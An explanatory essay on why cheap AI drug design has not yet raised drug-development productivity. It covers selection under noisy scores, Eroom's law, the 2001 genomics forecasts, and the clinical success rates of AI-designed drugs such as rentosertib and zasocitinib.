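A candidate can get a high score because it is good or because the score is wrong. Choosing the highest scores favours both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper about training AI models on imperfect scores, gives the formula for the simplest case. If the score equals true worth plus independent, normally distributed noise, then on average

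true advantage = apparent advantage × variance of worth ÷ (variance of worth + variance of noise)

That fraction equals ρ². At ρ = 0.3, a candidate that scores ten points above average is actually 0.9 points better than average. More searching still helps in this case, but the actual gain is far smaller than the gain in scores.

The results can be worse if the errors have fatter tails than the true values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated up to 65,536 candidates, each with a true value and an error, and picked the one with the highest sum of the two. When the errors were normally distributed, the winner's true value kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but when the errors were extremely fat-tailed, the winner was hardly better than average however many candidates there were, because the highest scores were almost entirely error.

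Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that the effect is only weak when the measure's errors are normally distributed, but can be harmful when they have fatter tails. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), searching for higher scores stays useful when true worth has a fatter tail than the errors, but becomes useless and then harmful as the errors' tail gets fatter.

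The errors in a prediction can also be linked to a candidate's actual worth. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the worst candidate gets the highest score. In drug design, a molecule might score well in a binding simulation because it is large and greasy, properties that also tend to make it a bad drug.

A search through many more designs is also likely to reach types that nobody used to calibrate the score. The score may work well for familiar molecules but fail for unfamiliar ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this failure extremal Goodhart and compares it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. One partial defence is to choose at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of designs instead of always taking those with the highest scores.

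In docking, a computer fits each molecule in a library into a model of a protein and scores the fit. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) compared a library of 3 million molecules with libraries of more than a billion. The larger libraries contained molecules with better fits, but also more molecules that ranked highly because of flaws in the scoring.

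*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two searches for molecules that block a bacterial enzyme. The first docked 99 million molecules, and chemists tested 44, of which five worked. The second docked 1.7 billion, and chemists tested 1,521. In the second search, the hit rate was twice as high, the best molecules were more potent, and about fifty times as many worked.

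Having more candidates helped here despite the errors, but the chemists also ran 35 times as many tests, which accounts for most of the fifty-fold increase. The doubling of the hit rate is also uncertain, because five hits out of 44 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 25 per cent. And the tests measured whether a molecule blocked an enzyme, which is far from showing that it can cure an infection.

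### Proofs and game code

In a few fields, a computer can carry out the whole test. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it was 17 million lines long in the formal language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

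Dozens of people had compiled the proof's Lean code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written programs had checked the logic. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. Experts still had to judge whether the formal statement in Lean expressed the Riemann hypothesis.

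Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. A 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of AI still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses, but mathematicians could know the theorem was true without a readable explanation.

Decompilation, or rebuilding a program's source code from the finished program, has a similar advantage. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explained that an AI agent can compile its attempt and compare the result with the original. The work used to be slow and very difficult, but Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported that AI had made it so easy that a community site for it was closing.

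As in mathematics, easy checking encourages heavy use of computing. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, described rebuilding a first-person shooter over three months with AI agents, which processed more than 500 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83 per cent of the game's functions now match the original byte for byte. No laboratory could physically test designs nearly that fast.

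The comparison works because the original game already exists. A studio designing a new game has no original to compare it with. Software can check that the new game runs, but only players can show whether it is fun.

### What simulation and existing data can settle

Most physical designs fall between a formal proof and a new drug in how far computation can replace testing. Simulation works well when scientists know the governing physics and can measure the conditions. It can rule out a bridge that would collapse under its own weight or a molecule too large for its binding site. But even with detailed simulation, the TYK2 chemists had a hit rate of only about 20 per cent in their first series.

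A simulation cannot show the effects of things it leaves out. Scannell and Bosley use the physics term "domain of validity" for the range of conditions in which a model works. Classical mechanics predicts the jump of a flea and the orbits of Neptune's moons, but not how a star's gravity bends light. Similarly, a simulation of a molecule binding to one protein may be accurate without showing how the liver breaks the molecule down or whether blocking that protein helps patients.

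AI models trained on laboratory results share the limits of those results. Suppose an AI score has a correlation of 0.9 with an assay, and the assay has a correlation of 0.4 with benefit to patients. If the score contains no other information about patient benefit, its correlation with that benefit is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. Predicting the assay perfectly would raise this only to 0.40, so the AI could replace the assay but would be no better than the assay at replacing a clinical trial.

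In stroke research, an AI that perfectly predicted animal results would still have recommended drugs that failed in patients. By 2007, at least 883 candidate drugs had shown some effect in animals, and researchers had tested 97 of them in stroke patients. Only two clearly worked, according to a review that Scannell and colleagues cite. One reason was timing. In animal studies of the drug tirilazad, researchers typically gave it ten minutes after the stroke, but patients in the failed human trials typically got it after five hours.

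Better laboratory models can raise the limit on how accurate predictions can be. Scientists isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. About ten years later, a research group created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells. Scannell and colleagues credit them with a critical role in developing the first wave of drugs that attack the virus directly, which now cure most patients. Replicons left out parts of the virus but kept enough of the relevant biology to predict which drugs would work in people.

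Existing data about people can also help predict whether a drug will work. Scannell and colleagues report an estimate that drug projects are roughly twice as likely to succeed if their target has support from human genetics. If people born with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's product may prevent it. Because inheritance assigns gene variants largely by chance, comparing people with and without the variant is a little like a natural experiment. But a variant acts from birth, while people usually start taking a drug after they become ill, and genetic data can't be used to tell whether a particular molecule is toxic.

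Ordinary medical records are harder to interpret than the results of a randomised trial, because patients who take a drug often differ from those who do not. They may be sicker, for example, and collecting more records does not remove that difference. A randomised trial deals with it by assigning treatment by chance. For a new molecule that nobody has taken, there are no patient records.

### Whether AI has improved prediction in patients

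Efficacy in patients is the hardest of these outcomes to predict. Several AI systems forecast clinical trial results, and reviews report seemingly good scores for them. Many of these scores use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* lists an AUC of 0.83 for a model that predicts toxicity and 0.78 to 0.81 for one that predicts approval. But the approval model relies partly on the results of earlier trials, so it cannot replace those trials.

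The same review reports F1 scores for a system called HINT, which predicts trial outcomes from the molecule, the disease and the rules on which patients can join. An F1 score combines the share of predicted successes that were right with the share of actual successes that the model found. HINT scored 0.665 in Phase I, 0.620 in Phase II and 0.847 in Phase III. F1 scores depend heavily on how common success is. At the success rates that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated, predicting success for every trial would score about 0.75, 0.53 and 0.79. The trials used to test HINT may have had different success rates, but its high Phase III score is less impressive than it looks.

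Past trials are also an unreliable test of language models. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models to forecast whether 675 Phase III cancer trials would be completed. The registry data revealed some outcomes, because the enrolment figure for a stopped trial is the number of patients who had joined before it stopped. The models could also identify many of the trials from their designs alone, giving the exact registry number for 43 to 69 per cent of them.

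Fezzi still found some forecasting skill after allowing for these problems, but less than in the raw scores. Completion is also much easier to predict than efficacy, since a trial can finish even if the drug doesn't work.

Evidence from earlier stages is broader but less relevant to patients. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence applications in clinical trial risk assessment* found that researchers often evaluate predictions of drug response on cells in a dish. According to *AI-guided ethnopharmacology for cardiovascular drug discovery*, most studies check a model against existing measurements held back from its training instead of running new experiments to test its predictions.

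*Navigating the Pharma 4.0 revolution*, a systematic review, found good predictive results in early drug discovery but no established benefit for patients. It rated most studies at high risk of bias, and most had not tested their models on outside data. Even *From Prompt to Drug*, which argues for largely automated drug discovery, accepts that AI has not replaced staged clinical trials for testing safety, dose and efficacy.

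Nobody has yet shown that AI has raised the correlation (ρ) between predictions and outcomes in patients. It may have, since even a valuable improvement would be hard to detect. Scannell and colleagues note that distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes a sample in the hundreds. By a standard statistical formula, distinguishing 0.5 from 0.6 takes about 760 drug candidates for each method, all with known results in people. Few diseases have had that many drugs in trials. The success rates of AI-designed drugs give only indirect evidence, since they also depend on which diseases and targets the companies chose.

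A better test would record AI forecasts before trial results are available and include drugs predicted to fail. Fezzi recommends a version of this, judging each model only on outcomes dated after its training data ends.

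## What happened when drug candidates became cheap before AI

Other technologies made drug candidates cheap before AI did. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, drug companies gained much faster ways to make molecules, test them in the laboratory and find proteins for them to act on. Enough time has passed to see how much patients benefited.

### Three technologies that made candidates plentiful

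Combinatorial chemistry makes many molecules at once from a small set of building blocks, rather than one by one in the traditional way. In one method, a chemist attaches the first part of each molecule to tiny resin beads, divides the beads among 20 vessels and adds a different building block to each vessel. The chemist then mixes all the beads, divides them again and adds the next block. Three rounds of 20 blocks take 60 reactions and give 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, different molecules.

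In high-throughput screening, robots test compounds by putting a little of each into one of hundreds of tiny wells on a plastic plate, adding the protein the drug should act on, and often reading the result as a change in light.

DNA sequencing helps at an earlier point, when researchers are looking for a target, meaning something in the body for a drug to act on. Sequencing determines the order of the chemical letters in a genome. Researchers can compare the genomes of people with and without a disease to find genes that may contribute to it. The proteins those genes encode are possible targets.

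| Technology | What became easier | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial chemistry | Making molecules | About 800 times as many per chemist per year, over the 1980s and 1990s |
| High-throughput screening | Testing them on a protein | Cost down tenfold since the mid-1990s |
| DNA sequencing | Finding possible targets | Over a billion times faster since the 1970s |
| X-ray crystallography | Working out a protein's shape | At least 1,000 times fewer hours of work than 50 years earlier |

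Scannell and Bosley took these figures from a 2012 review that Scannell had written with three colleagues. The 800-fold figure comes from journal articles published from 1997 to 2003, and Scannell and his colleagues qualified it with "perhaps". The screening figure comes from a 2008 article on the future of the method. The cost of sequencing a human genome also fell about 15-million-fold. The first took more than ten years and cost $3 billion, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, and one now costs around $200, according to Fortune (2026).

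Screening is a physical test, so the industry got cheap early tests as well as cheap designs, but trials in patients stayed slow and expensive.

### Eroom's law

New drugs did not become cheaper. Until about 2010 the FDA approved 20 to 30 a year, according to Scannell's OECD essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. After inflation, research spending per approved drug roughly doubled every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a hundredfold rise overall. The 2012 review named this trend Eroom's law. Eroom is Moore spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid long-run improvement in computer chips.

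This history does not isolate the effect of cheap candidates, because nobody knows how many drugs there would have been without them. They did not start the decline, which began in 1950, decades before combinatorial chemistry. They were also unlikely to reverse it through savings alone. Even if the nonclinical stage had been free, a trend that doubles costs every nine years would have cancelled the 40 per cent saving in under seven years.

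To do better than that, the new tools had to produce drugs that failed less often in people, and they do not seem to have done so. Scannell and Bosley cite studies in which drug candidates were more likely to fail in clinical trials in recent decades than in the 1970s.

Demand for molecules did not keep growing as they got cheaper. Several companies that had built huge combinatorial libraries soon replaced them with smaller ones based on a few promising structures. The early libraries were skewed toward molecules that were easy to make, many of which were not much like drugs.

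The decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010, and the number of approvals has roughly doubled since. In a 2020 paper, Ringel, Scannell and colleagues described this partial recovery and found that each new drug now had fewer eligible patients, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases. More recently, in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell said that the number of drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010. If approvals doubled while that ratio stayed level, research spending must have roughly doubled too.

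### The 2001 forecast

In 2001, as scientists published the first drafts of the human genome, the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the consulting firm McKinsey warned in a report, *The Fruits of Genomics*, that genomics would make drug research more expensive before making it cheaper. Existing drugs acted on 483 targets, and the genome might add 5,000 or more, according to Hirschler, in *The road from kindergarten to medicine is long and expensive*. The forecasters expected more drugs to fail as companies worked on more of these unfamiliar targets. They predicted that the average cost of a new drug, including failures, would rise from $800 million in 2000 to $1.6 billion in 2005 and then fall.

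Joe Dougherty, an analyst at Lehman, told Osborne, an editor at the trade publication BioWorld, that the trouble would show up in Phase II, "where you find out that you didn't quite understand the biology". He expected things to turn around in 2005. According to the report, the methods for checking whether a target mattered in a disease were too weak to help much in the near term. A spokesman for the genomics company CuraGen objected that the report had left out the growing power of computers, which could sort through the many targets and save time. In effect, he thought that better ranking could replace some of the tests.

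The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) was more hopeful. In June 2001 it estimated that a new drug cost $880 million and that genomics could save up to $300 million of that, according to *Boston Consulting Group Quantifies Benefits of Genomic Technologies for Streamlined Drug Discovery* (2001). A second instalment in July said genetics could at best save two years and more than $500 million per drug, but called the work a high-stakes game, as Drug Discovery Online's *Potential for high risks, huge rewards in drug research and development* (2001) reported. Some people in the industry were promising more. LifeSciVC's *Medicinal Chemistry In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with a 2001 quotation about genomics from Mark Levin of Millennium that sounds like a chief executive talking about AI today.

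The pessimists were right that costs would rise. *Development costs for a new pharmaceutical*, a chart from the German drug industry's association, vfa, gives estimates of $802 million for 2001 and $970 million to $1.6 billion for 2005, so the forecast matches the top of the range. But Eroom's law alone would have raised costs from $800 million to about $1.18 billion in those five years, before inflation. The cost figures can't show whether the forecast was right about the cause, because they would be much the same if genomics had made no difference. It may well have been right, and Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, thinks the industry's later record seems to support it.

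The forecast was too optimistic about the recovery. Drugs per dollar kept falling until about 2010, when research spending came to $2.17 billion per new drug, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. The cost trend since then is unclear because estimates use such different methods. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* lists a mean of $1.34 billion from public data on 63 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, and about $2.8 billion from the confidential records of ten large companies. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated $879 million. All of these estimates are well above the $380 million or less that BCG's best case implied.

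### Why drugs became more expensive

The 2012 review proposed four causes of Eroom's law, and Scannell later put more weight on a fifth. Only some of these causes imply that testing was the limit.

One cause is competition from older drugs. When a patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies that work equally well, often at about a tenth of the price. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90 per cent now. A new blood pressure pill has to beat good drugs that cost almost nothing. This makes a successful new drug less valuable, so it would discourage companies from buying designs even if trials were free and unlimited. This competition also affects testing indirectly by pushing research towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory tests are a poor guide to what will help patients.

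Regulation increased the number and size of the tests each drug needed. The United States tightened its rules in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects. Regulators added more requirements after later scandals and rarely removed any. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, since regulators probably reflect what society expects of them. Few people would want doctors to go back to treating patients as "experimental material", as many did in the 1950s.

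A third possibility is that companies spent too much. Research had been so profitable for so long that managers answered most problems with more money and staff. In that case they could have cut their budgets without losing many drugs, and neither tests nor ideas were the limit. This explanation fits the years before 2000 better than the years since, when financial returns on research have fallen. Scannell thinks returns have recently been below the cost of capital. Lower returns should have discouraged waste, yet companies get no more drugs per dollar than they did in 2010.

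The review also blamed overconfidence in brute force, the belief that screening more molecules against more targets would produce more medicines. From the 1980s, companies usually began with a single protein and looked for the molecules that bound to it most tightly. Many of these compounds had other faults that chemists could not fix later.

The pharmacologist James Black and his colleagues had worked very differently in the early 1970s, when they developed a class of drugs that reduce stomach acid. As Scannell recalls it, they tested some of their compounds in live animals, which showed the effect on acid, the drug's path through the body and its side effects all at once. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but the chemists learned much more from it.

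Scannell and Bosley argue that the best laboratory and animal models fell out of use because they succeeded. Good models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led to good drugs, the drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in both the diseases and the models. That left diseases whose models predict poorly. Even a small drop in average predictive validity could then cancel out the benefit of much faster screening. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, add that early researchers often skipped the models, and that they found every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects.

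If that is right, testing was the limit because the assays were poor, not because companies had too few of them. Running a poor assay faster only produces more false positives in the same time. Better models would help, but companies have a weak incentive to pay for them. Once an early trial shows that a target works in people, competitors can pursue it without having paid for the model that found it. By contrast, a company can patent a new molecule. According to Scannell, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

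This account is more popular than the evidence warrants. Nobody has measured how the validity of disease models changed between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley criticise the common claim that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit", because people who make it tend to infer that the remaining discoveries are harder from the same decline in productivity they are trying to explain. Their own account risks the same circularity if the main sign of bad models is that drugs keep failing. Much of this literature also comes from Scannell, who now runs a drug company.

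The five causes can all be true at once, and none of these works estimates how much each contributed to the hundredfold rise in costs. Stricter regulation, brute force and poor models all suggest that informative tests were scarcer than molecules. Cheap generics and overspending would have raised costs even if tests had been plentiful, so Eroom's law is not a measure of the testing bottleneck alone. But the history shows that making vastly more candidates and screening them cheaply was not enough to produce more drugs per dollar.

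### Targets with genetic support

Better hypotheses do seem to help, since projects with genetic support succeed roughly twice as often. Under the success rates from Sertkaya and colleagues, one in eight drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market. If genetic support raised that to one in four, a company would need to put four drugs into trials for each approval instead of eight, even if trials worked the same way.

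The twofold figure comes from comparing projects that companies chose for their own reasons, so factors other than genetic support may explain some of the gap. For example, genetically supported projects may involve diseases that are simpler to treat. Researchers also study a target's genetics more closely once a drug against it has worked, which could make genetic support look more predictive than it was.

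Still, genetics probably explains part of the recovery after 2010. Scannell credits it with matching drugs to patients who share the same genetic fault. These patients often have rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, for which laboratory models can predict fairly well. In 2001 the genome mainly gave researchers a long list of new drug targets. As sequencing became cheap enough to use on large numbers of patients, researchers could also use genetic data to choose among those targets.

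This took a long time, which is a reason not to judge a new technology by its first decade. Scannell compares AI in drug research to electric power in American factories. Owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt factories around power at each workstation.

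So far, genetics has helped much less with common diseases, where any single gene usually plays a small part. For these diseases, companies still learn most of what they need to know from trials in patients.

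## AI-designed drugs: how many there are and how they fare in trials

The first drug that its makers credited to AI entered human trials in January 2020, and more than a hundred have followed. The results so far suggest that AI helps companies make molecules that people can tolerate, but nobody has shown that those molecules are more likely than earlier candidates to treat a disease.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

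"AI-discovered" has no official definition. The FDA's approval records do not show whether a developer used AI, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Every count therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose and how the person counting defines the term.

AI can help choose a drug's target, design the molecule or predict how the molecule will behave. Rentosertib, a lung drug from Insilico Medicine, has one of the stronger claims to being AI-designed because Insilico credits AI with both the target and the molecule. Zasocitinib has a weaker claim because its designers used physics-based simulation with some machine learning and aimed at a known target. Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus, which helped design zasocitinib, has said he would not call the molecule, found in 2020, the first approved AI drug, according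 to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

Other cases are even harder to classify. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, describe a Phase III trial in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose tumour targets for individual cancer patients. They see this more as making decisions for particular people than as developing drugs.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027, the number of approved AI drugs will be one or zero depending on the definition.

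### How many there are

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, reports that 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials. Of these, 57 had not completed Phase I, 52 had completed Phase I but not Phase II, and eight had completed Phase II. Some of the drugs may no longer be in development.

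Trade publications give higher totals. One, cited by IntuitionLabs, counted more than 173 programmes in clinical development in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. Much of this sevenfold rise probably comes from changing definitions. A more careful study had already found 67 such drugs in trials in 2023, and the 2026 count is about two and a half times that number.

Another estimate in the same survey puts investment in AI drug discovery since 2019 at roughly $60 billion, or about $340 million for each of the some 175 programmes in trials. This is not the price of a design, because much of the money went on software, trials and abandoned projects, and some is still unspent. But it shows that total spending can be high even when the cost per molecule is very low.

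The industry's whole pipeline is far larger, with about 13,600 pairings of a drug with a target in preclinical and clinical development, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026). a16z's *Uneven Frontiers*, which draws on counts from the data firm Citeline and FDA approval lists, reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled while the FDA has kept approving around 50 new drugs a year. Its author, who runs the drug development company Formation Bio, concludes that development, rather than discovery, is the main bottleneck.

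A doubled pipeline with flat approvals looks like a growing backlog, but it could have other causes:

drugs in development = drugs started per year × average years in development

If companies start 2,000 drugs a year and each stays in development for five years, the pipeline holds 10,000 drugs. That number doubles if companies start 4,000 a year or if each drug takes ten years. More starts should eventually lead to more approvals, unless the extra drugs fail more often. On the average durations from Sertkaya and colleagues, a drug that entered the nonclinical stage in 2018 would not reach the market until about 2028, so some of the increase in approvals may be still to come. Longer development would leave approvals flat, but the cause could be longer trials, even if no drug is waiting for a place in one.

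AI-designed drugs are also too few to have caused the doubling, and the pipeline stopped growing at about the time AI design tools spread. Citeline's 2026 count dipped, according to BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*. Citeline thinks that a change in how it counts may explain part of the dip and that the total has probably been fairly flat for several years. If AI design tools are producing many more candidates, most of them have not yet become projects that Citeline counts.

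### Success rates so far

The usual benchmark is a Boston Consulting Group study, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024). It examined the pipelines of "AI-native" biotechnology companies, which build their research around AI. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, these companies had put 75 molecules into trials since 2015, and 67 were still in trials in 2023. In Phase I, 80 to 90 per cent of the molecules succeeded, compared with a historical 40 to 65 per cent. In Phase II, about 40 per cent succeeded, close to the historical average.

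Jayatunga and colleagues concluded that AI is very good at designing or identifying molecules with drug-like properties. Their conclusion fits what each trial phase tests. Success in Phase I depends heavily on a molecule's chemistry, but even a well-made molecule will fail in Phase II if it acts on the wrong target.

The Phase I results may reflect cautious choice of projects rather than good design. Bender and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, point out that most AI-derived programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Nobody has compared AI-designed molecules with conventional ones for the same targets, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* adds that the sample was small and not random.

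The Phase II figure is weaker still. The data firm PitchBook, which quotes the same success rates, counted only ten completed trials, apparently in Phase II, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook compared the 40 per cent success rate with an industry average of 29 per cent and saw an improvement, while Jayatunga and colleagues used a higher average and saw none. Ten trials are too few to settle which is right, since four successes in ten are compatible with any true rate from about 12 to 74 per cent.

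Suppose the Phase I gain is real and permanent. If Phase I success rises from 60 to 85 per cent and the other rates from Sertkaya and colleagues stay the same, a drug entering human trials has a 17.6 per cent chance of approval instead of 12.5 per cent. For each approval, companies then need fewer Phase I trials but still need to put 4.8 drugs into Phase II.

IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data, has published a more recent comparison. It verified which programmes had used AI, which left a fairly small group. Their Phase II success rate was on par with that of other programmes. IQVIA takes this as mildly good news, because more of the drugs should have failed in Phase II if AI had only been helping weak drugs get through Phase I. Too few of the AI programmes had finished Phase III to analyse. Success rates for the industry as a whole were unchanged from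 the year before.

### Rentosertib, zasocitinib and some that failed

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It blocks TNIK, a protein nobody had linked to fibrosis before, according to a lead investigator. In a Phase IIa trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo, as AIAIAI.FYI reports.

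The result is encouraging for a target chosen by software. But with 71 patients split between placebo and different doses, a few unusual patients could shift a group's average a lot, and 12 weeks is short for a chronic disease. According to the paper reporting the trial, AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others. Insilico gave the drug to its first Phase III patient in September 2026. The Phase III trial will enrol about 320 people at 47 centres in China, and each will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year.

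Zasocitinib is further ahead. In its two main Phase III trials, about 70 per cent of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent of those on placebo. The FDA has given the application a priority review, and the European regulator is also examining it. The results are strong evidence that computation can help produce a very good molecule for a known target. Since nobody used AI to find this target, they reveal little about whether AI can find new ones.

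BenevolentAI, which used AI to look for treatments, had a typical Phase II failure. Its eczema cream, BEN-2293, was safe in a 28-day trial of 91 adults but missed the trial's goals for both itch and inflammation, the company announced in April 2023. According to IntuitionLabs, BenevolentAI then laid off 180 people. Fortune (2025) reported that the company left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025 and merged with another company.

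DSP-1181, the obsessive-compulsive disorder drug that began human trials in January 2020, seemed safe, but Exscientia and its Japanese partner dropped it after Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions often involve competition and business strategy as well as how well a drug works. Someone calculating success rates has to decide whether a drug like this passed or failed Phase I, and with so few drugs, that choice can change the rate by several percentage points.

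A well-designed drug can also prove unsafe. Schrödinger, whose software helped design zasocitinib, stopped developing the cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment.

Some companies have run out of money for trials while they still had drug candidates to test, and cheaper design would not have helped them much at that point. In May 2025 Recursion, which had recently bought Exscientia, dropped three drugs that were already in human trials. One was REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. In a Phase II trial, lesions had shrunk in half of the patients on the high dose and in 28 per cent of those on placebo. A spokesperson told Fortune that the cuts were "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger, while Fortune described them as cost-cutting. Absci got promising early data for its first AI-designed antibody, but then looked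 for a partner rather than pay for further trials itself.

### Time saved before the clinic and time spent in it

AI companies claim impressive speed. Exscientia said the exploratory research for DSP-1181 took less than 12 months, against an industry average of about four and a half years. Insilico said it found both the target and the molecule for rentosertib in under 18 months. Generate Biomedicines took an antibody against the COVID-19 virus from computational design to clinical trials in 17 months, then paused the work as the market changed.

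These are the companies' own figures for their best projects, and they leave out the time spent building the software. Haque and Sai-Palm found a median of 6.5 years from a company's founding to its first Phase I trial. Later projects should be quicker, since a company only has to build its software once.

Trials take about as long for an AI-designed drug as for any other. Rentosertib's Phase III trial began in September 2026, and its main results should arrive around October 2029, so the trial will take about twice as long as the discovery work. Generate is testing GB-0895, an asthma antibody that it optimised with AI, in two Phase III trials of 786 people each. The first began in December 2025. Generate expects to finish enrolling patients in the first half of 2028 and to have results by early 2029. Generate's CEO has said that the drug reached Phase III within four years, and Phase III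 will add about three more.

The time saved is still valuable. If AI does cut exploratory research from four and a half years to one, every later step happens three and a half years sooner. At the 11 per cent annual return that Sertkaya and colleagues assumed, a given profit is then worth about 44 per cent more at the start of the project. Patients also get the drug earlier. But a company gains this only for drugs that work, because starting a trial sooner for a drug that fails mainly brings the failure forward.

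### Where an improvement would help most

In a perspective article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026, Bender and colleagues ask why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in its productivity statistics. They call the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". One co-author, the physician David Shaywitz, set out the argument in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026). Jack Scannell is another co-author, so the article is not independent support for his earlier work on predictive validity.

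Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and the chance of success at each stage of drug development, and found that higher success rates in clinical trials, especially around Phase II, helped most. Stage costs and success rates from Sertkaya and colleagues give a similar result. The table shows how much the cash cost per approved drug, including the cost of failures, falls if a single stage improves by a fifth.

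| Stage | Stage costs a fifth less | A fifth fewer failures | Success rate a fifth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 5.6% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Phase I | 2.3% | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Phase II | 4.1% | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Phase III | 6.2% | 8.7% | 15.2% |

Cutting Phase II failures by a fifth saves nearly three times as much as making the whole nonclinical stage a fifth cheaper. Of all the phases, Phase II saves the most on this measure because so many drugs fail there. If each phase's success rate rises by a fifth instead, Phase III saves the most, because drugs that fail there have already cost the most. On either measure, preventing failures in the later trials saves more than making design cheaper.

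Yet developers have concentrated on early discovery. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, because data on early discovery are plentiful. Public databases hold more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but a drug has to do more than bind to a target, and companies have brought only thousands of drugs to market.

The data can also mislead. In a supplement to the article, Bender and colleagues describe an analysis of bitter-tasting compounds that identified parts of sugar rings as a sign of bitterness. Many bitter natural products happen to contain sugars, so the result probably reflected a quirk of the collection rather than a cause of the taste. People can easily spot this mistake, but similar biases in drug data are usually harder to see.

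### Crowding around known targets

Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who says he believes in AI for biology, expects cheap design to make the drug industry less productive for three to five years before productivity improves. He made this argument on the website LifeSciVC in October 2026, and Pearlman has summarised it.

Booth argues that AI lets small teams do drug-design work that once needed a large company. But the models learn from existing data, so they do best with familiar targets and kinds of molecule, and he thinks they predict poorly elsewhere. Many teams therefore aim at the same few targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and at least 30 targets have more than 30 programmes each.

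He expects the strain to come after design, as companies compete for toxicology laboratories, for specialists who can manufacture a drug to the required standard, and for patients. If 100 programmes against one target all entered Phase II at the average trial size from Sertkaya and colleagues, they would need 23,500 people. At the usual success rate, 36 would go on to Phase III and need at least another 22,700. Companies could probably find that many people with psoriasis, but not with a rare cancer. Many of the drugs that got through would then turn out no better than existing treatment.

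Other counts also show that drug development is concentrated on a few targets. According to L.E.K. Consulting, about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the pipeline involve just 37 targets, or roughly 90 pairs per target. In *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology, and Why AI Could Make Crowding Worse*, liangchang counts more than 300 clinical programmes for CD19, a protein on the surface of some blood cancer cells. He adds that developers have a financial motive to choose proven targets, because investors find a win against one easier to understand, which makes the next round of funding easier to raise.

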